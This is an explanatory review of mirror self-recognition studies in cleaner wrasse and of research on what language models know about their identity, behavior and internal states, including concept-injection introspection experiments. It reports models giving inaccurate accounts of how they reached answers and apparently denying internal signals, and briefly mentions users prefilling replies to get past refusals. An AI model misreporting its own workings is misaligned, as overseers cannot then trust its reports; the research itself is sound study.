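Gallup reviewed the paper before publication and was not persuaded. Quanta Magazine's *A 'Self-Aware' Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018) reports that he suggested a wrasse might be scraping its throat to show the "other" fish where its parasite was. He also objected to the brown marks because they resemble parasites, which wrasse react to instinctively. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, concluded that only humans and some great apes had convincingly shown self-recognition.

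De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, focused on whether the fish could feel the injected marks. The transparent marks showed that feeling a mark was not enough to cause scraping, but the fish might need to both feel and see a mark. Rhesus monkeys ignore paint on their faces but will use a mirror to groom around a head implant, which they can both see and feel. De Waal also pointed out that scraping is a standard movement in many fish. He would have been more convinced by a new behavior that appeared only with a mirror.

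Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, responded with a series of controls:

| Mark on the fish's throat | What the fish could see | Number of fish | Throat scrapes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Mirror | 14 | 2.36 |
| Brown | Covered mirror | 14 | 0 |
| Transparent | Mirror | 8 | 0 |
| Blue or green | Mirror | 6 | 0 |
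| Brown | Neighbor with a brown mark | 6 | 0 |
| Brown, injected deeper | No mirror | 6 | 2.50 |
| Brown, injected deeper | Mirror | 6 | 2.75 |
| Brown | Mirror, for the first time | 9 | 0.44 |

All 14 fish in the first row scraped at least once. Fish given the deeper injections, which probably hurt or itch, scraped whether or not they had a mirror. Blue and green marks are easy to see and involve the same shallow injection as brown ones, so feeling a mark while seeing one is not enough to make a fish scrape.

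The fish did not scrape at blue or green marks, which supports Gallup's point that they care about parasites. But caring about parasites does not explain why a fish would scrape its own throat. Wrasse normally bite parasites they find on other fish, and in the 2019 study, wrasse shown brown marks on the mirror itself neither bit the marks nor scraped.

The test with a marked neighbor is the most useful control because it tests several objections at once. Each fish had a brown mark and could see another fish with one. If wrasse scrape to signal to another fish, or because they see a parasite on one, they should have scraped here. At the rate in the first row, six fish would have scraped about 28 times in two hours, but they did not scrape at all. But a neighbor may show its throat less often than a reflection does, since a wrasse's reflection rears up whenever the wrasse does.

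According to Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), Gallup and Anderson also explained the rearing, suggesting that a wrasse learns that the other fish copies it, then moves to get a better view of that fish's throat. Kohda and Sogawa replied that a wrasse would need to know a good deal about its own posture to do this. Gallup and Anderson's suggestion also doesn't explain the scraping.

Scraping is common, as de Waal says, but so is grooming in chimpanzees, and nobody rejects their results for that reason. The relevant evidence is where the fish scrape. In the 2022 study, they scraped their faces and bodies about 3.5 times an hour under all conditions, and only the throat scraping changed. There is still less evidence for wrasse than for chimpanzees, which also examine themselves in mirrors even when unmarked. Nearly all the evidence that wrasse pass comes from one movement in response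 to one kind of mark.

### Recognizing a photograph

An animal could pass the mark test by noticing that its reflection moves when it moves, without remembering what it looks like. The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed this explanation, called kinesthetic-visual matching, in the 1990s. A photograph does not move, so Kohda, Bshary and colleagues used photographs to test this explanation in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023).

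Before they had seen a mirror, 10 wrasse attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers about equally, around 25 times in five minutes. All 10 then lived with a mirror and passed the mark test. Afterward, they attacked a stranger's photograph 20 times on average but their own only 1.4 times. When the researchers combined two fish in one picture, the number of attacks depended on the face. The fish attacked their own face on a stranger's body twice on average, and a stranger's face on their own body 19 times.

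The wrasse may have come to know the fish in the mirror only as a harmless acquaintance. Territorial fish tolerate a neighbor that stays in its place but attack one that leaves and comes back, so to test this possibility, the researchers hid a familiar neighbor for a day and then showed the wrasse a photograph of its face. Eight wrasse attacked the neighbor's face about nine times, a stranger's about 18 times and their own 1.5 times. But these fish had lived with a mirror for months and had known the neighbor for only a few days, so their own face may just have been more familiar.

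Another experiment is harder to explain by familiarity. Eight fish that had lived with a mirror but had never been marked each saw a photograph of itself with a brown spot on the throat. Six scraped their own throats. None did so after seeing an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. The fish had nothing under their skin to feel, so this experiment deals with the irritation objection better than any of the earlier controls.

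The effect was small in most of the fish. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three scraped only once in an hour. The fish also always saw the marked self-portrait before the hour-long control with an unmarked one. Even so, a single scrape is meaningful because this species almost never scrapes its throat without a reason.

Kohda and colleagues concluded that wrasse have a mental image of their own faces and probably "private self-awareness", or awareness of their own inner states. In *Self-awareness in fish?*, the psychologist Alain Morin (2023) objected that some unknown mechanism might explain the results without a mental image, which is true but could be said of almost any experiment. His stronger objection is that even if the fish do have an image of their faces, that would be only one "tiny" part of private self-awareness. Wrasse recognize other fish by their faces, and remembering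 one more face, their own, need not involve awareness of thoughts or feelings.

### Sizing up a rival

Larger wrasse usually win fights, so it would help a wrasse to know its own size. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, showed photographs of unfamiliar wrasse to 15 fish. The wrasse in the photographs were 10% larger than the fish viewing them, 10% smaller or the same size. At first the fish were about equally aggressive to all three. Eight of them then spent a week with a mirror and passed the mark test, while the other seven had no mirror.

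When shown new photographs, the fish with mirror experience were less aggressive toward larger and same-sized strangers than toward smaller ones. The others stayed aggressive. A partition kept the fish from seeing the photograph and the mirror at the same time, but those with mirror experience often swam back and forth between them, especially when the stranger was larger.

Kobayashi and colleagues infer that the fish remembered their own size and went to the mirror to check it. They describe the wrasse as the first nonhuman animal shown to have private self-awareness, and suggest that it may also have metacognition. The data do not support all of these claims. The full statistical analysis showed that the mirror reduced aggression, but not that it changed how the fish responded to size. Also, a fish that was unsure which was bigger should have checked the mirror most when the stranger was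 its own size, but the fish checked most when the stranger was larger.

The trips to the mirror may have another explanation. The fish often swam alongside the mirror with their fins spread, much as wrasse do when they face a rival, so a fish provoked by a large stranger might have been displaying at its reflection as if it were another fish. If the researchers' account is right, the wrasse has a self-model of its body size and uses it to choose its fights. That would be an impressive ability, but it requires only a representation of the body, not a second-order representation of the fish's own mental states.

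### Marking the fish first

In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (November 2025), Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Seven first attacked their reflections, typically for about nine minutes. Later, all nine lined themselves up with the mirror, leaned toward it or watched it as they swam away. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour, and none scraped until it had finished these movements. A seventh scraped later.

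Sogawa and colleagues argue that the fish could not have learned to recognize themselves so quickly unless they were already self-aware. But the group had run a similar test for the 2022 study, expecting fish without mirror experience to scrape little or not at all. Five of nine scraped, and Kohda and colleagues acknowledged that skeptics could see this as evidence against self-recognition. The result is evidence of rapid self-recognition only if we already accept that scraping shows self-recognition.

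In the 2025 study, the marked fish were also filmed for only 20 minutes before the mirror was uncovered, and the evidence that the marks did not itch came from earlier studies. Those studies had good controls, so itching is an unlikely explanation. Learning is more plausible, because half an hour with a reflection that copies every movement gives the fish many chances to learn, and cleaner wrasse can form a long-term memory from a single event, according to the 2023 paper.

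Explaining the fish's behavior by learning doesn't rule out self-recognition, just as it didn't rule out memory monitoring in monkeys. A fish that learns to treat the body in the mirror as its own has acquired a self-model, even if it learned by association.

Three of the fish came closer to the new behavior that de Waal wanted. On the third or fourth day, they picked up bits of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down, apparently watching the reflection. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were exploring how mirrors work. They now also interpret the odd movements in earlier studies as exploration *after* self-recognition, although the 2019 paper had presented those movements as a step toward it.

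### The missing replication

All of these experiments come from Kohda's laboratory at what is now Osaka Metropolitan University, though some co-authors work elsewhere. New students repeated the original test for the 2022 study, which makes a fluke or one observer's bias less likely. But no other laboratory appears to have published a replication. The magpie results show why one is needed, since the early successes did not hold up in a later study.

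The wrasse results are more consistent than the magpie results, and the group has also reported failures, including a cichlid's. A replication should be fairly easy, since the fish in the first study cost about $4 each, according to Distillations. Ideally, the people scoring the videos would not know which mark a fish had, and the researchers would show the photographs in random order.

Until then, it is reasonable to think that cleaner wrasse probably pass the mark test. Whether this makes them self-aware depends on what "self-aware" means. Gallup defines self-awareness as "the ability to become the object of your own attention" and thinks it brings an ability to understand other minds. But children recognize themselves in mirrors long before they pass standard tests of understanding what other people believe, and Kohda and colleagues note that some brain damage removes mirror self-recognition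 but not the understanding of other minds. A wrasse that passes probably has a self-model of how its body looks. The rest of what Gallup associates with self-awareness needs separate evidence, so the researchers' cautious 2019 interpretation still fits the results better than their later claims.

### One origin, many degrees or a common inheritance

Gallup thought that an animal either is self-aware or is not, and that self-awareness arose once, in the ancestor of the great apes and humans. De Waal calls this the "Big Bang" theory. It explains why apes pass the mirror test and monkeys fail. But if it is right, every apparent success by a dolphin, elephant, magpie or wrasse must be a mistake, so a single well-replicated success outside the apes would refute it.

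De Waal proposes instead that self-awareness comes in degrees and that no animal lacks it entirely. His evidence includes an experiment in which female capuchins made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with an unfamiliar monkey. In 2019, he placed the wrasse at about the level of monkeys, below apes.

That ranking looks doubtful if the photograph results hold up, because the wrasse would have done something that monkeys have not done without special training or a mark they can feel. The abilities that make up self-awareness can probably vary separately, so a species can be ahead on one and behind on another, and wrasse need not be more self-aware than monkeys in general. De Waal's broader point, that self-knowledge comes in degrees, does not depend on a single ranking.

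The Osaka group rejects both views. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, propose that many failures on the mirror test are false negatives and that vertebrates share self-awareness through common ancestry. Sogawa and colleagues date its origin to no later than the first bony fishes, about 450 million years ago.

This is a lot to infer from one species of fish. Wrasse and apes could have evolved the ability separately, as bats and birds evolved flight. Some failures surely are false negatives, but if researchers can explain every failure that way, no result will count against the theory. The theory would gain much more support if a variety of ordinary fish passed tests suited to them. Photographs of larger and smaller rivals, like those Kobayashi and colleagues used, need no mark and might work as a test for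 other species that rank themselves by size.

### What a small brain can do

The cleaner wrasse has a much smaller brain than the ravens that failed the mirror test, and its brain is only average for its family relative to body size. If the wrasse does recognize itself, that weakens the correlation between mirror self-recognition and general capability across species, but it doesn't settle whether high capability requires or guarantees a self-model.

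The wrasse may also be more capable than its brain size suggests. A cleaner meets its client fish around 2,000 times a day, and the clients often want their parasites removed while the cleaner would rather eat their mucus. Wrasse can tell individual clients apart and take account of what other cleaners can see. Kohda and colleagues cite studies in which wrasse matched primates at waiting for a better reward and outperformed capuchins, chimpanzees and orangutans at a foraging task. However, that task was based on how wrasse feed, and nobody seems to have given them a broad set of tests of general learning ability.

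Cleaner wrasse's social skills fit the idea that self-recognition goes with understanding others, but their diet could explain their success on the mirror test just as well. They feed by looking for small dark spots on other fish's skin, so they are unusually well equipped to notice a mark. Comparing them with related wrasse that are social but do not clean other fish would help separate the two explanations.

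Comparing individual wrasse would test the link with general capability more directly. Almost all of them pass after a week with a mirror, so there is little variation in pass rate to study. But when researchers marked the fish before showing them a mirror, some started scraping within an hour and others never did. With enough fish, researchers could test whether those that recognize themselves sooner also do better on unrelated learning tasks.

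## What language models know about their identity, behavior and methods

A language model has no body to recognize in a mirror, but researchers can ask about its name, writing style, habits and problem-solving methods, and check its answers. A correct answer does not always show that the model has privileged access to this information.

### Names and abilities

In an ordinary chat, a model can read its name in its system prompt, instructions that the user usually doesn't see. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) left out the system prompt and asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, letting them give several guesses with a probability for each. The models identified with the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but did not know their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5) or their tier (such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in increasing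 order of size).

A model can learn its name only from its training or a prompt, so not knowing it is more a lack of information than a failure of self-monitoring. But a model could learn about its abilities by testing them. Variengien asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave about the same estimate as the much less capable Haiku 5.5. Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date, an inference anyone who knew the date could have made.

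Variengien suspects that models judge their own abilities mainly by what their training text says about older models, even though they have practiced on millions of hard tasks. If so, models will underestimate themselves more as they become more capable, unless developers correct this.

Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, and an index score is an odd thing to ask a model for. A model can place itself on the index only if it knows how recent models scored, and its training data may be too old to include those scores. Models do have some idea of which individual questions they will get wrong, so it would be fairer to ask them which of 100 programming tasks they could finish.

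Models sometimes get even their family wrong. The survey *who do llms self identify as* put eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", to 190 models in eight languages, five times each and without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The overall rate was about 8%, so a minority of models made most of the mistakes. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 got its name wrong, it nearly always called itself Claude, which fits the common suspicion that Moonshot trained it on Claude's output. Claude Opus 4.8, a capable model, gave wrong names when asked in Chinese. A model's training data seems to affect these answers more than its capability does.

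### Recognizing their own writing

Researchers have also shown models pieces of text and asked whether they wrote them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 at picking its own summary out of a pair. GPT-4 may have done better by picking the better summary rather than by recognizing its own. Stronger models would then score higher only because they write better. Llama 2, the weakest writer, could not tell its own summaries from those of either GPT model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose whichever answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it.

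When the three models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4's confidence differed at all between its own summaries and those by others, and even GPT-4 nearly always answered that it was not the author.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested 10 newer models on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of them. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82% of the time on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, but a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. When asked to choose the writer from a list of all 10 models, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The models' explanations often linked good writing with those two families.

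GPT-5 was among the most capable models in the study, but it almost never recognized its own writing. Part of the problem was reluctance, since it reasoned in one case that it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. In another case, it ruled out GPT-5 as the writer on the mistaken assumption that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. A mistake like this makes it hard for a model to recognize its own work, however well it can judge style.

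Post-training may matter more than capability for whether a model recognizes its own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognized its own text on a variety of tasks, while the base version, which is the same size but had only learned to predict text, did poorly. Post-training may have taught the chat version something about itself, or just given it a more recognizable style.

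These experiments only weakly resemble the mirror test, though people sometimes call them mirror tests for language models. A chimpanzee can see its reflection move when it moves, but a page of text doesn't respond to anything the model does. The text also has no equivalent of the mark used in the mirror test, because it contains no hidden fact about the model for the model to discover. The task is closer to recognizing one's own handwriting, which a friend could also do.

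Pascal (2026), in *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?*, argues that such tests copy the visual mirror test too literally, and prefers Alexandra Horowitz's experiment in which dogs sniffed altered samples of their own scent. Pascal thinks the mirror test measures whether an animal notices when something about itself differs from what it expects. By that reasoning, a better test would alter something a model had written earlier in a conversation and see whether the model noticed.

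*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original test by giving models a simulated body. The model saw a room through the body's eyes but could not see the body's color directly. It had to find a mirror, work out the body's color and walk to the matching cube. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in about 90% of runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71%, Gemma 4 26B in 57% and Ministral 3 14B in less than 10%. Gemma looked in the mirror in every run, so its failures came from how it used what it saw.

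Stronger models seem to be better at this, although the margins of error imply only about 21 runs per model. The models had instructions to find the cube that matched their own color, whereas nobody told Gallup's chimpanzees to look for a mark. *MirrorBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier mirror tests for robots, which usually simplify the task or give the machine a lot of prior knowledge. Sonnet also stated its body color before seeing the mirror in 62% of runs, so its statements about itself were not always based on evidence, even though it usually chose the right cube.

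### Predicting their own behavior

A model with privileged access to its own behavior should be able to predict that behavior better than another model can, even one trained on many examples of it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence to complete, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model about the answer it would give to that prompt, such as what the answer's second character would be, without letting it write the answer out first.

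Untrained models did about as badly as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained Llama 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. They then did the same with the roles reversed. On kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training, each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it:

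| Model making the prediction | Accuracy about Llama 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict their own behavior better than the other model does, so a difference in general predictive ability doesn't explain the advantage. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behavior hardly improved its predictions. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude, without including any new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35% of the time and its old behavior 22% of the time.

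Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by starting to produce the answer internally, then reading off the second character. This would explain why models failed to predict details of longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since they can't produce a whole story internally before replying.

The advantage also disappeared on a more useful question, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

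Self-prediction may require a certain level of capability. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points, and Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to simulate an answer and examine it in one go. Above that level there is no clear trend. GPT-4o was more capable than Llama 70B but predicted itself about as well, though some models may be easier to predict than others.

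Llama and GPT-4o are also very different models, which makes the comparison less convincing. Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o can because its predictions and behavior share the same tendencies, and a model similar to Llama might have the same advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with closely similar ones, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

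The study covered 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and tested their knowledge of grammar and their word predictions. In the grammar experiment, the researchers took pairs of sentences such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep" and measured how much more probable a model found the first one:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favored one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match those of a closely related model. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, a model's replies matched its relatives' probabilities about as well as its own, and only unrelated models differed significantly. Llama and GPT-4o are unrelated, so some of the self-prediction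 advantage that Binder and colleagues found could have come from differences between the models rather than privileged access.

Larger models showed no more privileged access than smaller ones. Models with at least 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately when the researchers asked them directly than when the researchers compared their probabilities, while smaller models were less accurate when asked. The larger models' replies also agreed more closely with the probabilities of other large models. The larger models seem to know more about English and understand the questions better, but they don't seem to know more about themselves.

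Both studies could be right, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to describe themselves. Comparing a model with a near-twin is also a very strict test, since the model may have little unique to know about itself. For now, it is reasonable to think that models have little privileged access to their behavior by default, and that training can give them a limited amount. Repeating the self-prediction experiment with a near-twin as the rival predictor would show whether training gives them even that much.

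### Reporting what drives a decision

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) asked models to report something closer to a motive. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, describe and extend their method. The researchers invent characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is shopping for a washing machine, and give each one random weights for five features, such as noise and price. A product's value to the character is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights:

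U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

The model learns which of two products the character would choose, but is never shown how heavily the character weighs each feature. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighs each feature and compare its answers with the weights that best explain its choices. The model can't rely on common sense to answer, because a character may prefer noisy washing machines.

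Plunkett and colleagues found that models could describe how much weight they gave different factors when making choices, and that they improved with training. This does not quite establish privileged access, because an observer could work out the weights from a list of the choices, as the researchers did. But the model had no such list in its context when it gave its report, so the information must have come from what training had changed inside it.

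Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the random weights accurately. Even that model learned to choose before it learned to report. Partway through a longer training run, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in the run, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

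This result counts against the idea that information an agent uses automatically also becomes something it can report. The smaller models used the weights successfully but could not describe them. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the reports tended to be the opposite of the truth, which nobody has explained.

Larger models clearly did better here, but size was not the only factor. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed before, gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough in the network for later parts to put them into words.

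### Explaining how they reached an answer

Models also describe their methods fluently, but the descriptions can be wrong even when the answers are right. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

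The model had learned how to explain addition from people's explanations, but nothing in its training required those explanations to match the method it had learned for adding. Its explanation was much like those of Nisbett and Bellows's participants, who explained their judgments with a theory anyone could have supplied. This is one example from one fairly small model, so it can't show whether stronger models describe their methods better. There is no obvious reason they would, since correctly describing the two pathways would not help a model add.

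Comșa and Shanahan (2025) report in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then said its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times.

A model could also give an accurate explanation by luck. Atkinson and colleagues therefore proposed checking whether the same structure inside the model produces both the decision and the report. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences from the same data and chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

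The accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 of the network for both tasks. The inaccurate ones relied most on layer 38 for reporting but on layer 49 for choosing, so their reports apparently didn't draw on the layer that mattered most for their choices. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

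This test is appealing because nobody needs to check, or even understand, what the model reports. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so a model's score isn't enough to tell whether it is reliable. The accurate models were also all built on a later stage of a single training run than the inaccurate ones, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. A preference with five weights is also much simpler than most of the reasons people would like a model to report.

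*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in an 8-billion-parameter model, so shared structure does not require a very large model. The researchers trained the model to predict whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. The training examples described the model's behavior before this training, and that behavior then drifted slightly. When its old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time. Altering its activations also tended to shift its answers and explanations together (r = 0.89).

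This happened only when the training also kept the model's behavior close to what it had been. Without that constraint, the model described its old behavior better than its current behavior. Training can therefore make a model's explanations match its behavior more closely, but training on explanations alone may teach the model to describe how it used to behave.

### Inferring a fact about oneself

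A model's report may be accurate and depend on its internal workings without involving privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a word has a probability of p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose two next words are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. The more likely word's probability rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 72% at 1.5.

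A model can't read its temperature setting directly. When asked to estimate it, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having one. The researchers then told the model that it did have a temperature and asked whether the setting was high or low. At 0.5, the model answered that its temperature was probably low, because its recent replies had been consistent and focused. At 1.5, it rambled and did not answer correctly.

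The correct answer meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the model judged the temperature from the text. But anyone reading the same text could have reached the same conclusion. In a response that Atkinson and colleagues cite, Song and other researchers argue that introspection requires privileged access as well as a causal link. An easy test for privileged access is to give the transcript to a second model and ask it to guess the first one's temperature.

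Comșa and Shanahan offered these exchanges as illustrations and did not measure how often models get the answer right. Stronger models will probably be better at guessing their own temperature, since they know more about how language models work and can judge text more carefully. But they should also get better at guessing other models' temperatures, so a rising score would not show that they had gained special access to themselves.

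## Whether language models notice states planted inside them

A model can guess its sampling temperature by reading its own text, but anyone else who read the text could do the same. To test for privileged access, a researcher needs a known internal state that can't be inferred from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic met both requirements by using concept injection to plant the state in Claude models.

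### How concept injection works

The method takes four steps:

1. The researcher finds the concept's pattern. For bread, Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded one layer's activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for requests about other words.
2. The researcher adds this pattern to the same layer while the model handles a new prompt. If h is the layer's usual activations, v the pattern and α the strength of the injection, the new activations are h + αv.
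3. In the prompt, the researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
4. A second model grades the reply for detection (whether it reports an injection) and identification (whether it names the right concept).

For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 4, 1 and 2 for bread and averages of 3, 1 and 0 for other words. The pattern for bread would be 1, 0 and 2. At a strength of 2, the researcher would add 2, 0 and 4 to the layer's activations.

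Models often fail to notice a weak injection, while a very strong one makes the injected concept dominate the reply. When Lindsey injected "vegetables" too strongly, the model answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Lindsey also counts a success only if the model reports the injection before mentioning the concept. An injection makes a model more likely to mention the concept, so the model could notice that it was writing about amphitheaters for no reason and infer that someone had planted the idea. Anyone reading the reply could make the same inference. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" and then changed its answer.

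This rule reflects one of his four requirements for introspection. First, the model's report must be accurate. Second, the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network only because it learned to say so in training fails this requirement. Third, the state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it, which takes a second-order representation.

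To illustrate the fourth requirement, Lindsey imagines pushing a model toward the word "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", and the push would then make it say "love". The answer would be true, but the model would not have recognized anything about itself. This is less likely to happen when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, because a push toward "bread" does not by itself produce the word "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this test gives only indirect evidence of a second-order representation.

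### Four experiments on Claude

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect one. The 20% is the best result from a search over many layers and injection strengths, so a fresh test might give a somewhat lower figure. But a model that was only guessing would almost never name the right concept and would also raise false alarms.

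Opus 4.1 still failed on most trials. Sometimes it denied an injection that was clearly affecting its reply, as when it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

To test whether injections simply make a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. Yes answers did not increase. The model also did not seem to be claiming detection just to talk about the concept, since the detection rate was still 18% when the prompt let it discuss any concept after answering no.

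But explaining the experiment to the model made a big difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

The second experiment tested whether models confuse a planted concept with something they have read. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated word while it was reading. He then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models succeeded at both tasks far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injection did not just overwrite the text. But naming the word requires less self-knowledge here than in the first experiment, because making the model more likely to say "bread" is enough to produce the right answer.

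In the third experiment, Lindsey asked the model to say the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, without asking it to look for an injection. He filled in its reply himself with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually replied that it had been an accident. He then repeated the trial, but injected "bread" into the model's activations before the reply. The model was then more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect.

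The model therefore seems to check a reply partly against what it was about to say. This could be useful, since users sometimes write part of a model's reply themselves to get it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The result resembles choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make. But Lindsey changed the record of what the model had intended, while the people in those experiments accepted the wrong photograph though nobody had altered their memories.

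The fourth experiment tested whether models could control their internal states, rather than monitor them. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word. The match was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to. Even when he told them not to, it usually stayed above the level for other words. People have a somewhat similar difficulty when they try not to think about a white bear. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as telling the model to do it. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

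Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models tested, generally did best at monitoring. Among the other seven, detection of injected thoughts did not correlate strongly with capability. In the control experiment, the less capable models usually showed a larger difference between the two instructions. The models also differed in post-training and other ways, so the success of Opus 4 and 4.1 is only weak evidence that capability was responsible.

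### A signal that the answers hide

Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the work on open models, whose weights are public. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small programming model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. Because the injection had ended and the earlier text was the same with or without it, the model could answer correctly only by using what remained of its earlier activations.

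They also measured the probability of a "yes" instead of collecting written answers. In the basic version of the test, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone reading written answers would have seen "no" nearly every time and concluded that the model had not detected the injection.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how a model could in principle access its earlier states, and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a yes rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one. If we average the model's success on the two kinds of trial, its accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to about 70%:

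(39.9% + 99.2%) / 2 ≈ 69.6%

Even without the document, the model's inner layers contained signs of the injection. The researchers translated the activations at each layer into the words the model would have produced if it had stopped there. An injection made "yes" much more likely in the later layers, but this signal dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny having such abilities, but they did not test this.

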